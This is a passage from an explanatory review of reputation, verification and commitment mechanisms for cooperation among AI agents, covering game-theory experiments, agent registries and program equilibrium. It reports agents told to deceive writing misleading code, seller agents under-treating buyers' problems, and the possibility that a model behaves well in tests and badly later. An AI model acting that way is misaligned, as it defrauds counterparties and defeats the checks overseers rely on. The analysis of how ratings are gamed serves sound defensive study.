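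Jung and colleagues also warn that a high cooperation rate can hide a weakness. They separately tested the models over 30 rounds against programmed opponents, some generous and some designed to exploit them. The instruction-tuned models cooperated about as much with the exploiters as with the generous opponents, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated even more after its opponent had betrayed it. Such a model would look trustworthy among cooperators, but a cheat could easily exploit it.

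The reasoning models reacted to betrayal but often calculated only the payoff of the current round. When the researchers reminded Qwen3-8B that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, the gap between its cooperation rates with generous and exploitative opponents grew from 53 to 80 percentage points, even though the rules and payoffs were unchanged. One sentence in a prompt can therefore change how well a model appears to understand reciprocity.

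### How models decide who deserves a good name

Agents also have to judge what a record means. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate people as good or bad in 43,200 short scenarios. In each, a donor either helped or refused to help someone the model already considered good or bad.

Almost all the models agreed that helping a good recipient was good and refusing to help one was bad, but they disagreed about how to judge behaviour towards a bad recipient. Their answers can be compared with four norms from the theory of indirect reciprocity, which differ only in how they judge behaviour towards a bad recipient. Pires and colleagues simulated populations that followed each norm, assuming that everyone held the same opinions and that the recipient gained five times what the helper gave up.

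| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing to help a bad recipient | Cooperation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern-judging | Bad | Good | about 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | about 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | about 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | about 24% |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer and larger versions tended to move towards simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern-judging. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. In nearly all the models, judgements varied somewhat with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, and varied more with the topic of the scenario.

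The best norm depends on whether opinions are shared. When each member of the simulated population formed a private opinion, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell almost to zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, supported only moderate cooperation but lost much less of it. Under image scoring, an observer needs to know only what the donor did, so disagreements about the recipient don't matter.

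Telling a model to promote cooperation can backfire. When Pires and colleagues told four models that their ratings would influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. That helps when opinions are private, but simple standing supports more cooperation when opinions are shared. These simulations describe people who adopt the models' judgements and copy successful behaviour, so the percentages aren't predictions for groups of AI agents. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

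### Why the experiments disagree

The studies all use the word "reputation", but they gave agents different information and different ways to respond.

| Study | Who plays | What an agent learns about a partner | How it can respond to a bad record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CoopEval* | Six models, mixed | Moves and points in the last three rounds | Defect | Modest gains, none in one game |
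| ALIGN | Groups using one model | Public messages that describe and judge | Refuse to donate | 60–100% cooperation |
| RepuNet | Agents linked in a network | Written assessments, scores and gossip | Defect or end the connection | Cooperation survives |
| *SODE* | One model and a described stranger | A score and matching history | Defect | More cooperation with high scorers |

Lasting identities can't explain the disagreement, because agents kept fixed identities in both *CoopEval* and ALIGN. The amount of history an agent can look up is also unlikely to explain it, since *CoopEval*'s fuller histories produced no more cooperation.

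A better explanation is that agents in ALIGN were more likely to agree on what a record meant, because the gossip included a judgement and agents using the same model were likely to interpret it similarly. In *CoopEval*, six different models each had to judge a list of coded moves alone. If one model classifies a refusal to cooperate with a cheat as justified and another classifies it as cheating, they will treat the same player differently despite having the same facts. The failure of ALIGN's unexplained digits supports this explanation, as does the disagreement that Pires and colleagues found over bad recipients.

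Different models can still cooperate when mixed, though. The same six models scored 0.77 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the players in each pair had time to learn each other's behaviour. Cooperation based on reputation is harder, because strangers have to understand each player's behaviour.

Differences in prompts and payoffs could also contribute to the gap. Both *CoopEval* and ALIGN told agents to pursue their own payoff, but ALIGN added a step in which agents reflected on their long-term interests. Zhu and colleagues found that reflection helped some weaker models but was not the main cause of cooperation. ALIGN's main game was also simpler, since only the donor made a choice and there was no third player. But *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma is nearly as simple, so simplicity can explain only part of the gap.

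In an earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had language models play a donor game. Tewolde and colleagues point out that each model met only copies of itself and saw only its partner's most recent round and the most recent rounds of that partner's earlier partners. Zhu and colleagues add that the game had a fixed length, so purely selfish players would never donate. Any cooperation under those rules is better evidence of the models' habits than of reputation giving them a selfish reason to cooperate.

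One experiment could separate the two most likely causes of the disagreement. Groups of one model and mixed groups would play the same donation game, with half of each kind given a list of past moves and the other half given written gossip. If gossip raised cooperation as much in mixed groups as in single-model groups, the form of the record would be the main cause. If gossip worked only among copies of one model, ALIGN's success would be weak evidence that it works in markets where agents from different developers meet.

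## How are reputation systems for AI agents built, and how can they be gamed?

In the experiments on cooperation, researchers gave every agent a fixed name and an accurate record. On the open internet, somebody has to supply the names and records, and the people who run agents may have reasons to tamper with both.

### From registration to a buyer's decision

The simplest way to present an agent is an Agent Card, a public file in which the operator describes the agent's skills and how to reach it. The card is part of A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol from Google that lets agents from different organisations find one another, exchange messages and hand over tasks. Hu and colleagues say that A2A is designed to hide how an agent does its work. A card is therefore cheap talk. A buyer can learn from it what to ask for, but the operator of a bad agent can publish the same card as the operator of a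 good one.

In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed adding public records of identity and feedback. Their standard runs on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. An identity registry gives each agent a number, a reputation registry stores feedback, and a validation registry is meant to store independent checks of agents' work. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), A2A is for finding an agent to handle a task, and ERC-8004 is for deciding which agents to trust.

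Suppose a small company runs a translation agent called Quill.

1. The company registers Quill and receives a token, a unique entry on the ledger that it can keep or transfer. The token links to a file with Quill's description and services, which can include its Agent Card.
2. A buyer's agent finds Quill, sends it a contract to translate and pays, perhaps through x402, a system for small automatic payments between programs.
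3. The buyer's agent posts a number, such as 95, and can add labels for what it measures, such as "quality". It can also link to proof of payment, but doesn't have to.
4. The next buyer's agent asks for Quill's average rating. It has to specify which reviewers to include, and can restrict the average to one label. It then decides whether to hire Quill.

The registry stops Quill's owner and authorised operators from rating Quill, but anybody else can rate it, even without having hired it. An earlier, stricter draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent to sign a permission for each reviewer. Permissions would have kept out strangers with a grudge, but an operator could still have issued them to its own fake customers, as the draft acknowledges.

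Other proposals start with the people behind the agent. "Know Your Agent" schemes adapt the "Know Your Customer" rules that require banks to check their customers' identities. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed giving agents lasting identifiers, much like aircraft tail numbers, linked to safety certificates, past incidents and the identity of whoever deployed the agent. Hu and colleagues object that an operator can change an agent's model unnoticed, whereas modifying an aircraft leaves physical traces and requires a new certificate.

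This objection is weaker against naming the deployer, who stays the same when the model changes. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should link the operator, the service address, the model or software version, control of the wallet, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. An ERC-8004 token only has to belong to a wallet, whose owner can stay anonymous.

### Who is in the registry?

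For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in late January and early February 2026 until 13 May. They found no working validation registry.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
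| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents don't offer anything that a buyer could use. The analysis counts services that an agent's file declares, whether or not they work, although the abstract calls them "live". On Base, fewer than 8,000 agents had a valid file declaring a service at the end of the study, but more than 28,000 had ratings, so at least 20,000 had a reputation without a properly declared service.

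Empty entries aren't necessarily fraudulent. The platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses, perhaps for later use. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes two more suspicious patterns. In one, many wallets each register an agent, which is consistent with people collecting free tokens under many names. In the other, a single wallet registers many agents. The paper argues that limits per wallet don't stop the first pattern, and that registration fees or proof that the registrant is a real person don't stop the second. The claim about fees holds only if each registrant pays once, because with a fee for every registration, someone who registers 1,000 agents from one wallet pays 1,000 times.

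*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings across 26 blockchains on 3 August. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the ratings, while Base had 10% of the identities and 79% of the ratings. The number of identities is therefore a poor guide to how much the reputation system is used. Jin and colleagues report about 10,000 fewer identities on Base than Xiong and colleagues found almost three months earlier, so the two studies evidently count differently and can't be compared to measure growth since May.

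Programs pay one another. Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, averaging 5.5 cents. But most ratings seem to have little to do with these purchases. Xiong and colleagues found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had sent any payment of the kind x402 normally uses.

### How little it costs to move a score

Suppose Quill has nine honest ratings that average 80, and its operator wants an average of 90. The deployed registry allows almost any number, so a single fake rating of 180 is enough: (9 × 80 + 180)/10 = 90. A competitor could instead lower the average to zero with one rating of −720. If the registry limited ratings to 100, the operator would need nine fake ratings of 100. Posting a rating on Base typically costs $0.0027, so all nine would cost about 2.4 cents.

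Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a measure such as the median, the middle rating, which a single extreme value can't move far. That alone wouldn't protect Quill's buyers, because ten fake ratings of 100, at a cost of 2.7 cents, would make 100 the median of all nineteen ratings. The researchers also recommend limiting the influence of each reviewer and of each group of reviewers funded from the same source. These limits matter more because they make additional fake reviewers less useful.

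Average ratings can mislead even when everybody is honest. Some reviewers using the label "review" on Ethereum scored agents out of 5, while others apparently scored them out of 100. A 4 out of 5 and an 86 out of 100 are both good ratings, but averaging the raw numbers gives 45. On Base, most values above 100 were records of revenue, which a buyer's carelessly written program could count as excellent ratings.

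The finding that most reviewers are coordinated should be treated with some caution. Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers whose wallets first received money from the same account. This could group strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange, unless the researchers removed exchange accounts. Other evidence does point to automation. Large groups of reviewers used the same scores and labels across many agents, and one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

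These reviewers' aims are less clear. Among agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, which is hard to explain as simple self-promotion. There was also little money to gain, since the median agent with traceable payments on Base had received 70 cents. Faking a rating costs far less than that, but the study didn't test whether any buyer lost money by relying on a fake one.

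### Why newcomers have to pay dues

A cheat may be able to abandon a bad rating even if nobody can fake one. Suppose strangers play the prisoner's dilemma one round at a time, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and anyone can take a new name for free. If members trust every newcomer, a player can defect, change its name and defect again, earning 3 in every round while an honest player earns 2. Cooperation then fails at any continuation probability δ, because the bad ratings stay with abandoned names.

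Members can prevent this by making newcomers pay dues. In its first round, a newcomer has to cooperate while its established partner defects, so the newcomer earns 0. Other members then accept it, and it earns 2 in every later round. It can expect

0 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2δ/(1 − δ).

A newcomer that refuses to pay defects too and earns 1. It remains an outsider, so it has to start again under another name. Doing this forever brings in

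1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Paying dues is at least as good when 2δ ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 1/2. The same threshold deters established members from cheating. A member that cheats another gains 1 point today, but has to take a new name and pay dues in the next round, so it loses 2 points if that round happens. Cheating therefore brings no expected gain if 2δ is at least 1.

Hu and colleagues describe Friedman and Resnick's 2001 result on free names in two ways. They write in one passage that cooperation collapses, and in another that no equilibrium does better than one in which newcomers pay dues. The calculation supports the second description. Cooperation can survive free names if players value the future enough, but newcomers have to accept a loss. Here the newcomer and its partner earn 3 points between them in the first round instead of 4, so each arrival lowers the community's total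 by one point.

Dues also have to rise with the temptation to cheat. If cheating a member earned 5 points instead of 3, a cheat would gain 3 points over cooperating. At δ = 0.9, one round of dues takes away 1.8 points on average, which is too little to deter cheating. Two rounds take away 3.42, which is enough. A market where newcomers could steal large sums would need long or heavy dues, which would keep out some honest newcomers. Operators that often start new agents would owe dues for each one, unless new agents could share the operator's existing reputation.

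### Can a better formula defeat fake reviewers?

In a Sybil attack, an attacker creates many false identities to manipulate a system that counts or rates participants. John Douceur argued in 2002 that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities. A company can limit these attacks by checking every seller's documents, but ERC-8004 has no central authority that does this.

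Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman showed in 2005 that no useful symmetric formula can stop a cheat from gaining reputation through false identities. A symmetric formula uses only the pattern of who rated whom, so swapping the participants' names doesn't change the scores. Suppose a market has 100 agents, and the best-rated one is called Ada. A cheat creates 100 false identities and has them rate one another exactly as the real agents did. The false copy of Ada has the same position among the fakes as Ada has among the real agents, so a symmetric formula must give both the same score. The formula can avoid rewarding the cheat only by giving everyone the same score, which would make it useless.

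This result doesn't apply to asymmetric formulas, which start from someone the buyer already trusts. One such formula treats trust like water flowing through pipes from the buyer to the reviewers it knows, from them to agents they have rated, and so on. An agent's score is the largest amount that can reach it. If the only pipe from the real participants to a cheat's identities carries 2 units, none of those identities can score above 2, however highly they rate one another. But a thousand of them could each score 2, so the buyer still shouldn't count them as a thousand independent recommendations. An honest newcomer with no connection to the buyer scores 0 and has to find a first customer willing to take a risk.

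ERC-8004 makes an asymmetric approach possible by requiring buyers to choose which reviewers to include. For example, a company could count only ratings from its regular suppliers. An agent without such contacts needs someone to tell it which reviewers are reliable, but Xiong and colleagues say the expected systems for rating reviewers don't exist yet.

### Laundering a record

Reputation laundering separates an agent's record from the behaviour that earned it. Hu and colleagues describe three forms. In *config-swap laundering*, Quill's operator replaces an expensive model with a cheap one and keeps the name and ratings. In *clean-slate laundering*, the operator drops a name with bad ratings and starts again under a new one. In *fork laundering*, someone makes a close copy of a trusted agent, modifies it and benefits from its resemblance to the original.

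Dues discourage agents from escaping a bad record by starting over under a new name, but they don't help when the model behind a name is swapped, because the name stays the same. The swap may be honest, since companies routinely update their models. Fork laundering depends on buyers trusting a copy because it resembles the original. A copy registered separately has its own number and starts without ratings, so a buyer that checks the number has no reason to credit it with the original's record.

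ERC-8004 also makes it easy to sell a reputation, because an agent's owner can transfer its token. The registry clears the payment address after a transfer, but the ratings stay with the agent's ID number. The ledger records the transfer, so a careful customer could ignore earlier ratings or give them less weight.

An operator can also build a genuine record and then exploit it, which Hu and colleagues call speed washing. Suppose Quill completes 1,000 translations at five cents each in one afternoon, earns a top rating for each and then takes a $5,000 job that it never delivers. Its record is still 99.9% positive, but the top ratings cover only $50 of work in total, so they were weak evidence of how Quill would behave with $5,000 at stake. Requiring a certain number of completed deals is therefore a poor way to make agents earn trust when a machine can complete thousands in a day.

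Xiong and colleagues suggest requiring proof of payment, or giving more weight to ratings backed by larger payments. Either would make ratings harder to fake, but neither is enough if one person controls the wallets on both sides of the payment. That person could send $100 back and forth until the payments added up to $5,000, and would lose only the transaction fees. If a marketplace took 5% of each payment, creating the same record would cost $250. Requiring a deposit that cheaters forfeit would also make cheating more expensive.

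### Do buyers' agents use ratings well?

A reliable rating helps only if buyers take it into account. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for businesses, message the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first offer it received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering better quality.

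The market's basic actions don't include posting a review, although the researchers mention reviews and ratings as possible additions. The bias towards first offers still matters for reputation, because a better-rated seller has little chance to compete if the buyer accepts an offer before comparing sellers. A seller's operator would therefore gain more from faster replies than from a better record.

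Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied expert services, such as car repair, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Four sellers and four buyers, all played by GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. Each buyer had a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the sellers knew which. A treatment that cost the seller 2 fixed only small problems, while one that cost 6 fixed both. Buyers received 10 if the treatment worked and paid either way. They could also stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

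In some markets, buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds. Erlei and Meub call this reputation, but buyers could see only their own past results. The experiment therefore tested whether buyers learn from their own experience, not whether they use public ratings.

Sellers told to maximise their own earnings almost always gave the cheap treatment to buyers with big problems, whether or not the buyers could recognise the sellers. The buyers kept returning once prices were low enough. A buyer who always gets the cheap treatment has a 50% chance of receiving 10, so it does better to stay out if the price is above 3.40. Buyers who could recognise these sellers paid 4.11 on average. Together they earned about 55 over the 16 rounds, though they would have received 102 by staying out.

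Sellers without a stated goal cheated slightly less when buyers could recognise them, under-treating 87% of big problems instead of almost 100%. In an earlier experiment with people, the rate fell from 73% to 64%, so recognition didn't prevent much fraud there either. Standard theory predicts no effect in this game, because everyone knew which round would be the last.

The effect on buyers' earnings is harder to judge. Erlei and Meub report that buyers facing self-interested sellers earned 160 in total when they couldn't recognise the sellers, almost three times as much as when they could. But these sellers under-treated every big problem, at an average price of 3.95. If big and small problems were equally likely, a buyer should earn only about 1.05 per visit, and the group's total should stay below 102. Buyers probably earned 160 because far more than half of the treated problems were small,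 so the difference in earnings may come from the mix of problems rather than from recognition.

The sellers' instructions made a much larger difference. When Erlei and Meub told sellers to care only about fairness, or only about the combined earnings of buyer and seller, under-treatment fell to 2–6% in the unregulated markets. The sellers that pursued combined earnings set prices so low that they lost money. An operator that wants a profit has little reason to give its agent either instruction while buyers choose mainly by price.

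## Can verification and binding commitments take the place of reputation?

Reputation lets people guess what a partner will do from its past behavior. Software sometimes allows a more direct check. An operator can publish the program that will act on its behalf, and others can read it or run a copy. The program can also bind the operator. If the program pays a seller as soon as a delivery arrives, and the operator can't stop it, the seller doesn't need to know whether the operator is honest.

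In an interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), a computer scientist gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide its donations. Two people can't do the same because neither has source code for the other to run, but they do have partial substitutes. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts company bylaws and constitutions as commitment devices alongside code.

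### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Suppose two strangers play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each submits a program that reads the other program's code and then chooses a move. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that others can read and compare. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

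One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player earns 2. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and so earns at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players have no history, have no audience and never meet again.

Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* describes Tennenholtz's more general result that any outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself, which is 1 in this game. For example, one program might always cooperate while the other cooperates only two times in three, so that the first player averages 1.33 and the second 2.33. Reading each other's code doesn't settle which of these outcomes the players should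 choose.

The copy-only program is also fragile. If one player's file has an extra space, the two programs are no longer identical, so both defect. Adding a comment has the same effect, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Players can avoid this by agreeing on the exact text beforehand, but programmers who work separately are unlikely to write identical files.

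### Checking what the other program does

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call a program that cooperates only with copies of itself CliqueBot, and trace it to papers from the 1980s. Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot.

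It is harder to see what happens when two FairBots meet, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. The answer comes from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. Suppose a proof system can prove that, if it had a proof of some statement, the statement would be true. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself.

If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each program would find that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate too. The proof system can derive this from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

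FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot defects against such a program because it also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects.

A program can't search through endless proofs, so Duclaux and colleagues describe a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length, which still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. A bigger obstacle is that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

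Simulating the other program avoids the need for a proof, but two programs that simulate each other could run forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

Suppose ε is 5% and two of these programs meet. The first usually simulates the second, which in that simulation usually simulates the first, and so on. At every level, the program has a 5% chance of cooperating without running another simulation, so the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. The program at the end cooperates and each one above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate.

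| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Simulating program, ε = 5% | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects 95% of the time |

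Oesterheld likens the simulating program to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its partner. The arithmetic matches too. If a rival program cooperates with probability p, the simulating program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the rival earns

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

The rival therefore gains by cooperating more as long as ε is below 1/2, which means the chance that another simulation follows must be above 1/2. The threshold for δ in the repeated game is the same. Strangers have no repeated rounds with each other, so the simulated rounds serve that purpose.

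With more players, the simulations multiply. If each program has to simulate two others, it starts 2 − 2ε simulations on average. At ε = 5% that is 1.9, so the tenth generation would contain more than 600 simulations on average. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) does at least find that proof-based and simulating programs can cooperate with each other.

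### Cooperating with something similar

Programs may not need to see each other's full code to cooperate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that a single number describing how different two programs are can support the same cooperative outcomes as access to the full code, if it measures difference in the right way.

In the paper's example, each player chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both players choose 1, both programs always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, its program defects 20% of the time, but the gap of 0.1 also makes the other program defect 10% of the time. Each defection gives the defector 1 more point and its partner 2 fewer,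 so the player who lowered its threshold gains 0.2 points and loses 0.2 on average, which leaves it no better off. If cooperation were worth 3 points to the partner instead of 2, that player would still gain 0.2 but lose 0.3.

The players have to trust the source of the number, and Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could supply it. They also found that neural networks don't readily learn to use the number. Networks that started out random and repeatedly adapted to each other generally ended up defecting. Partial cooperation emerged only after the researchers had trained the networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

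A player might also cooperate with a partner that reasons the same way, because its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the partner will cooperate too. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason. Evidential decision theory takes such evidence into account. Under causal decision theory, a player should defect even against an exact copy, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice.

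*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) turns the evidential argument into a formula. Suppose both players plan to cooperate, and if one switches to defecting, the other also switches with probability s. Defecting then earns s × 1 + (1 − s) × 3 = 3 − 2s, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation when s is above 1/2. If both plan to defect, switching to cooperation earns 2s, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection, again when s is above 1/2. Cooperation is therefore the only stable choice above that threshold.

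Nine models each received a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single round. Without a score, all but GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%. Each result comes from only ten samples.

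The models' written reasoning often referred to their own payoff and rarely to the common good, which fits the incentive explanation. But most models still relied on the score when the researchers said it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely discounted it, and even their cooperation rates sometimes reached 100%. Kundu and colleagues cite a study that found a similar effect in people, who were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

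Models also overestimate how similar they are. When the similarity score measured how often two models gave the same answers to very difficult exam questions, they mostly defected and earned 1.02 points on average. When each model judged similarity by reading the other's answers and explanations, it gave a high score, and average earnings rose to 1.62. The mistake helped here, but a dishonest model could exploit it by imitating the way its victim explains things.

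Kundu and colleagues report that the best scores based on matching answers achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. They rank these scores second among the mechanisms in *CoopEval*, just above mediation, but they seem to be comparing their prisoner's dilemma results with averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, contracts, mediation and repetition all did better than 72%, and only reputation did worse.

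Telling a model that it is playing against itself has less predictable effects. In Long and Teplica (2025), *The AI in the Mirror*, two models played 20 rounds of a public goods game, contributing up to 10 points each per round. The researchers told them that their opponent was either "another AI agent" or the model itself. Being told the latter changed average contributions by up to about 4 points, but the direction depended on the instructions. Models told to be selfish mostly gave more to a supposed copy, while those told to pursue the common good mostly gave less.

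The "copy" in that experiment was a different model. The prompts repeated the opponent's name every round, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on these reminders, so they may have made it suspicious. With reworded prompts and no reminders, the differences were much smaller. In a third experiment, four real copies of Sonnet 4 with instructions to pursue the common good gave up to 2.5 points *more* when they knew who the other players were. So knowing that a partner is the same model is a poor basis for predicting cooperation.

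### When language models write the programs

Language models can write programs to play on their behalf, and others can read these programs more easily than the model itself. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. The test did not cover how a program would treat a partner that defects.

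The researchers then had Kimi K2 agents write programs for ten successive matches. Before each later match, an agent could see its opponent's previous program. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents wrote code meant to mislead, but they didn't score substantially more than their opponents.

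The programs inspected each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and relied on the history of play, much as tit for tat does. The agents still reacted to what they had read between matches, but once they had a partner they would meet again, direct reciprocity was enough. These results come from one model and don't show what agents would do in a single encounter, where inspecting code matters most.

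Superficial inspection can be worse than none. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code, a signal that any program could easily fake. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

### What an inspection can miss

Most AI agents run on models with billions of weights, and reading those weights doesn't reveal whether the agent will keep a promise. Running a copy of the agent helps, but only for the situations the tester thinks to try. The agent's behaviour also depends on the text it reads next and on the rest of its configuration, which the operator can change after the inspection.

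Operators also have good reasons not to reveal everything about their agents. If a buyer's agent has instructions to pay up to $900, a seller who reads them will ask for $900. Operators can publish only the part that has to be credible, such as a short program that releases the payment once the goods arrive, and keep the negotiating strategy private.

Partial information can still help. Duclaux and colleagues modelled players who receive only a belief about the other program, such as which model family it belongs to. In their simulated prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation increased as players learned more about each other. But a belief is useful only if it is accurate, and a seller's agent can make false claims about its model family.

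### Proving which configuration is running

Attestation is a way to prove which software a machine is running. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file does. *AI Identity* describes the strongest version, which uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The hardware computes the program's hash and produces a cryptographic proof that someone can check remotely.

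*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents a system of this kind called Omega. A user sends a request with a policy and a fresh random number. Omega runs the agent and returns the result with a report that covers the agent's code, the model, any add-on weights, the policy, the user's input and the result. The report also contains the random number, so the operator can't reuse an old report.

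An ordinary digital credential proves only an agent's identity. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that an agent can present a valid credential while running a compromised model. Attestation addresses this gap by proving that the software behind the identity is intact.

Attestation would expose a swap of the model behind Quill, the translation agent, because buyers could attach Quill's ratings to the hash and see when the hash changed. But the hash would also change if the operator corrected a spelling mistake in Quill's instructions. An extra space causes the same problem for CliqueBot. Either the new version of Quill starts without a record, or someone has to judge whether the change matters.

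Attestation also leaves a good deal unproved.

- It identifies the model but doesn't predict its behaviour. A model that behaves well in tests and badly later has the same hash throughout.
- It covers only what the system measures. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks the model, the tools and a hash of the instructions, but not the machine that runs them. In its simulation, the check happens only once, when a request first arrives.
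- It covers only the agent in question. An operator could run an attested agent that promises not to resell a buyer's data, and a second, unattested one that sells it.

An operator can keep its code secret and still use attestation. A reviewer examines the code privately and publishes the hash of the approved version, and buyers check that the agent's hash matches. Buyers then rely on the reviewer to be competent and honest, and on the chip manufacturer to keep its signing keys safe.

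### Mediators and contracts

A mediator can make cooperation stable without either player reading the other's code. For example, it can cooperate on the players' behalf if both delegate to it, and defect if only one does. This is similar to CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. But the mediator only checks that both players have delegated, so a stray space in one player's code doesn't prevent cooperation.

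The mediator has to control the moves of everyone who delegates to it. If a player can hand over the decision and then take it back, the other player has no protection. Both players also have to believe the mediator will follow its published rule.

Under a contract, players still choose their own moves, but a player who defects must give points to the other player. In this game, a transfer of 1 point is enough to cancel the gain from defecting, whatever the other player does.

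This assumes that someone always catches defectors and never accuses honest players. If the enforcer imposes a penalty of t points on defectors with probability p and on honest players with probability f, defecting raises a player's expected penalty by (p − f)t, which must be at least 1 to deter defection. With p at 80% and f at 5%, a penalty of 1.34 is enough. If p is 15% and f is still 5%, the penalty has to be at least 10.

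Mediation and contracts raised cooperation more than visible records did in experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, but the researchers' software enforced every rule perfectly. Outside the laboratory, a program on a blockchain can hold both players' deposits and pay them out automatically, but it can't assess the quality of a translation. That requires an arbiter, and if the amount owed exceeds the deposit, collecting the rest requires a court that can reach the operator's other assets.

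### Does reputation disappear or move?

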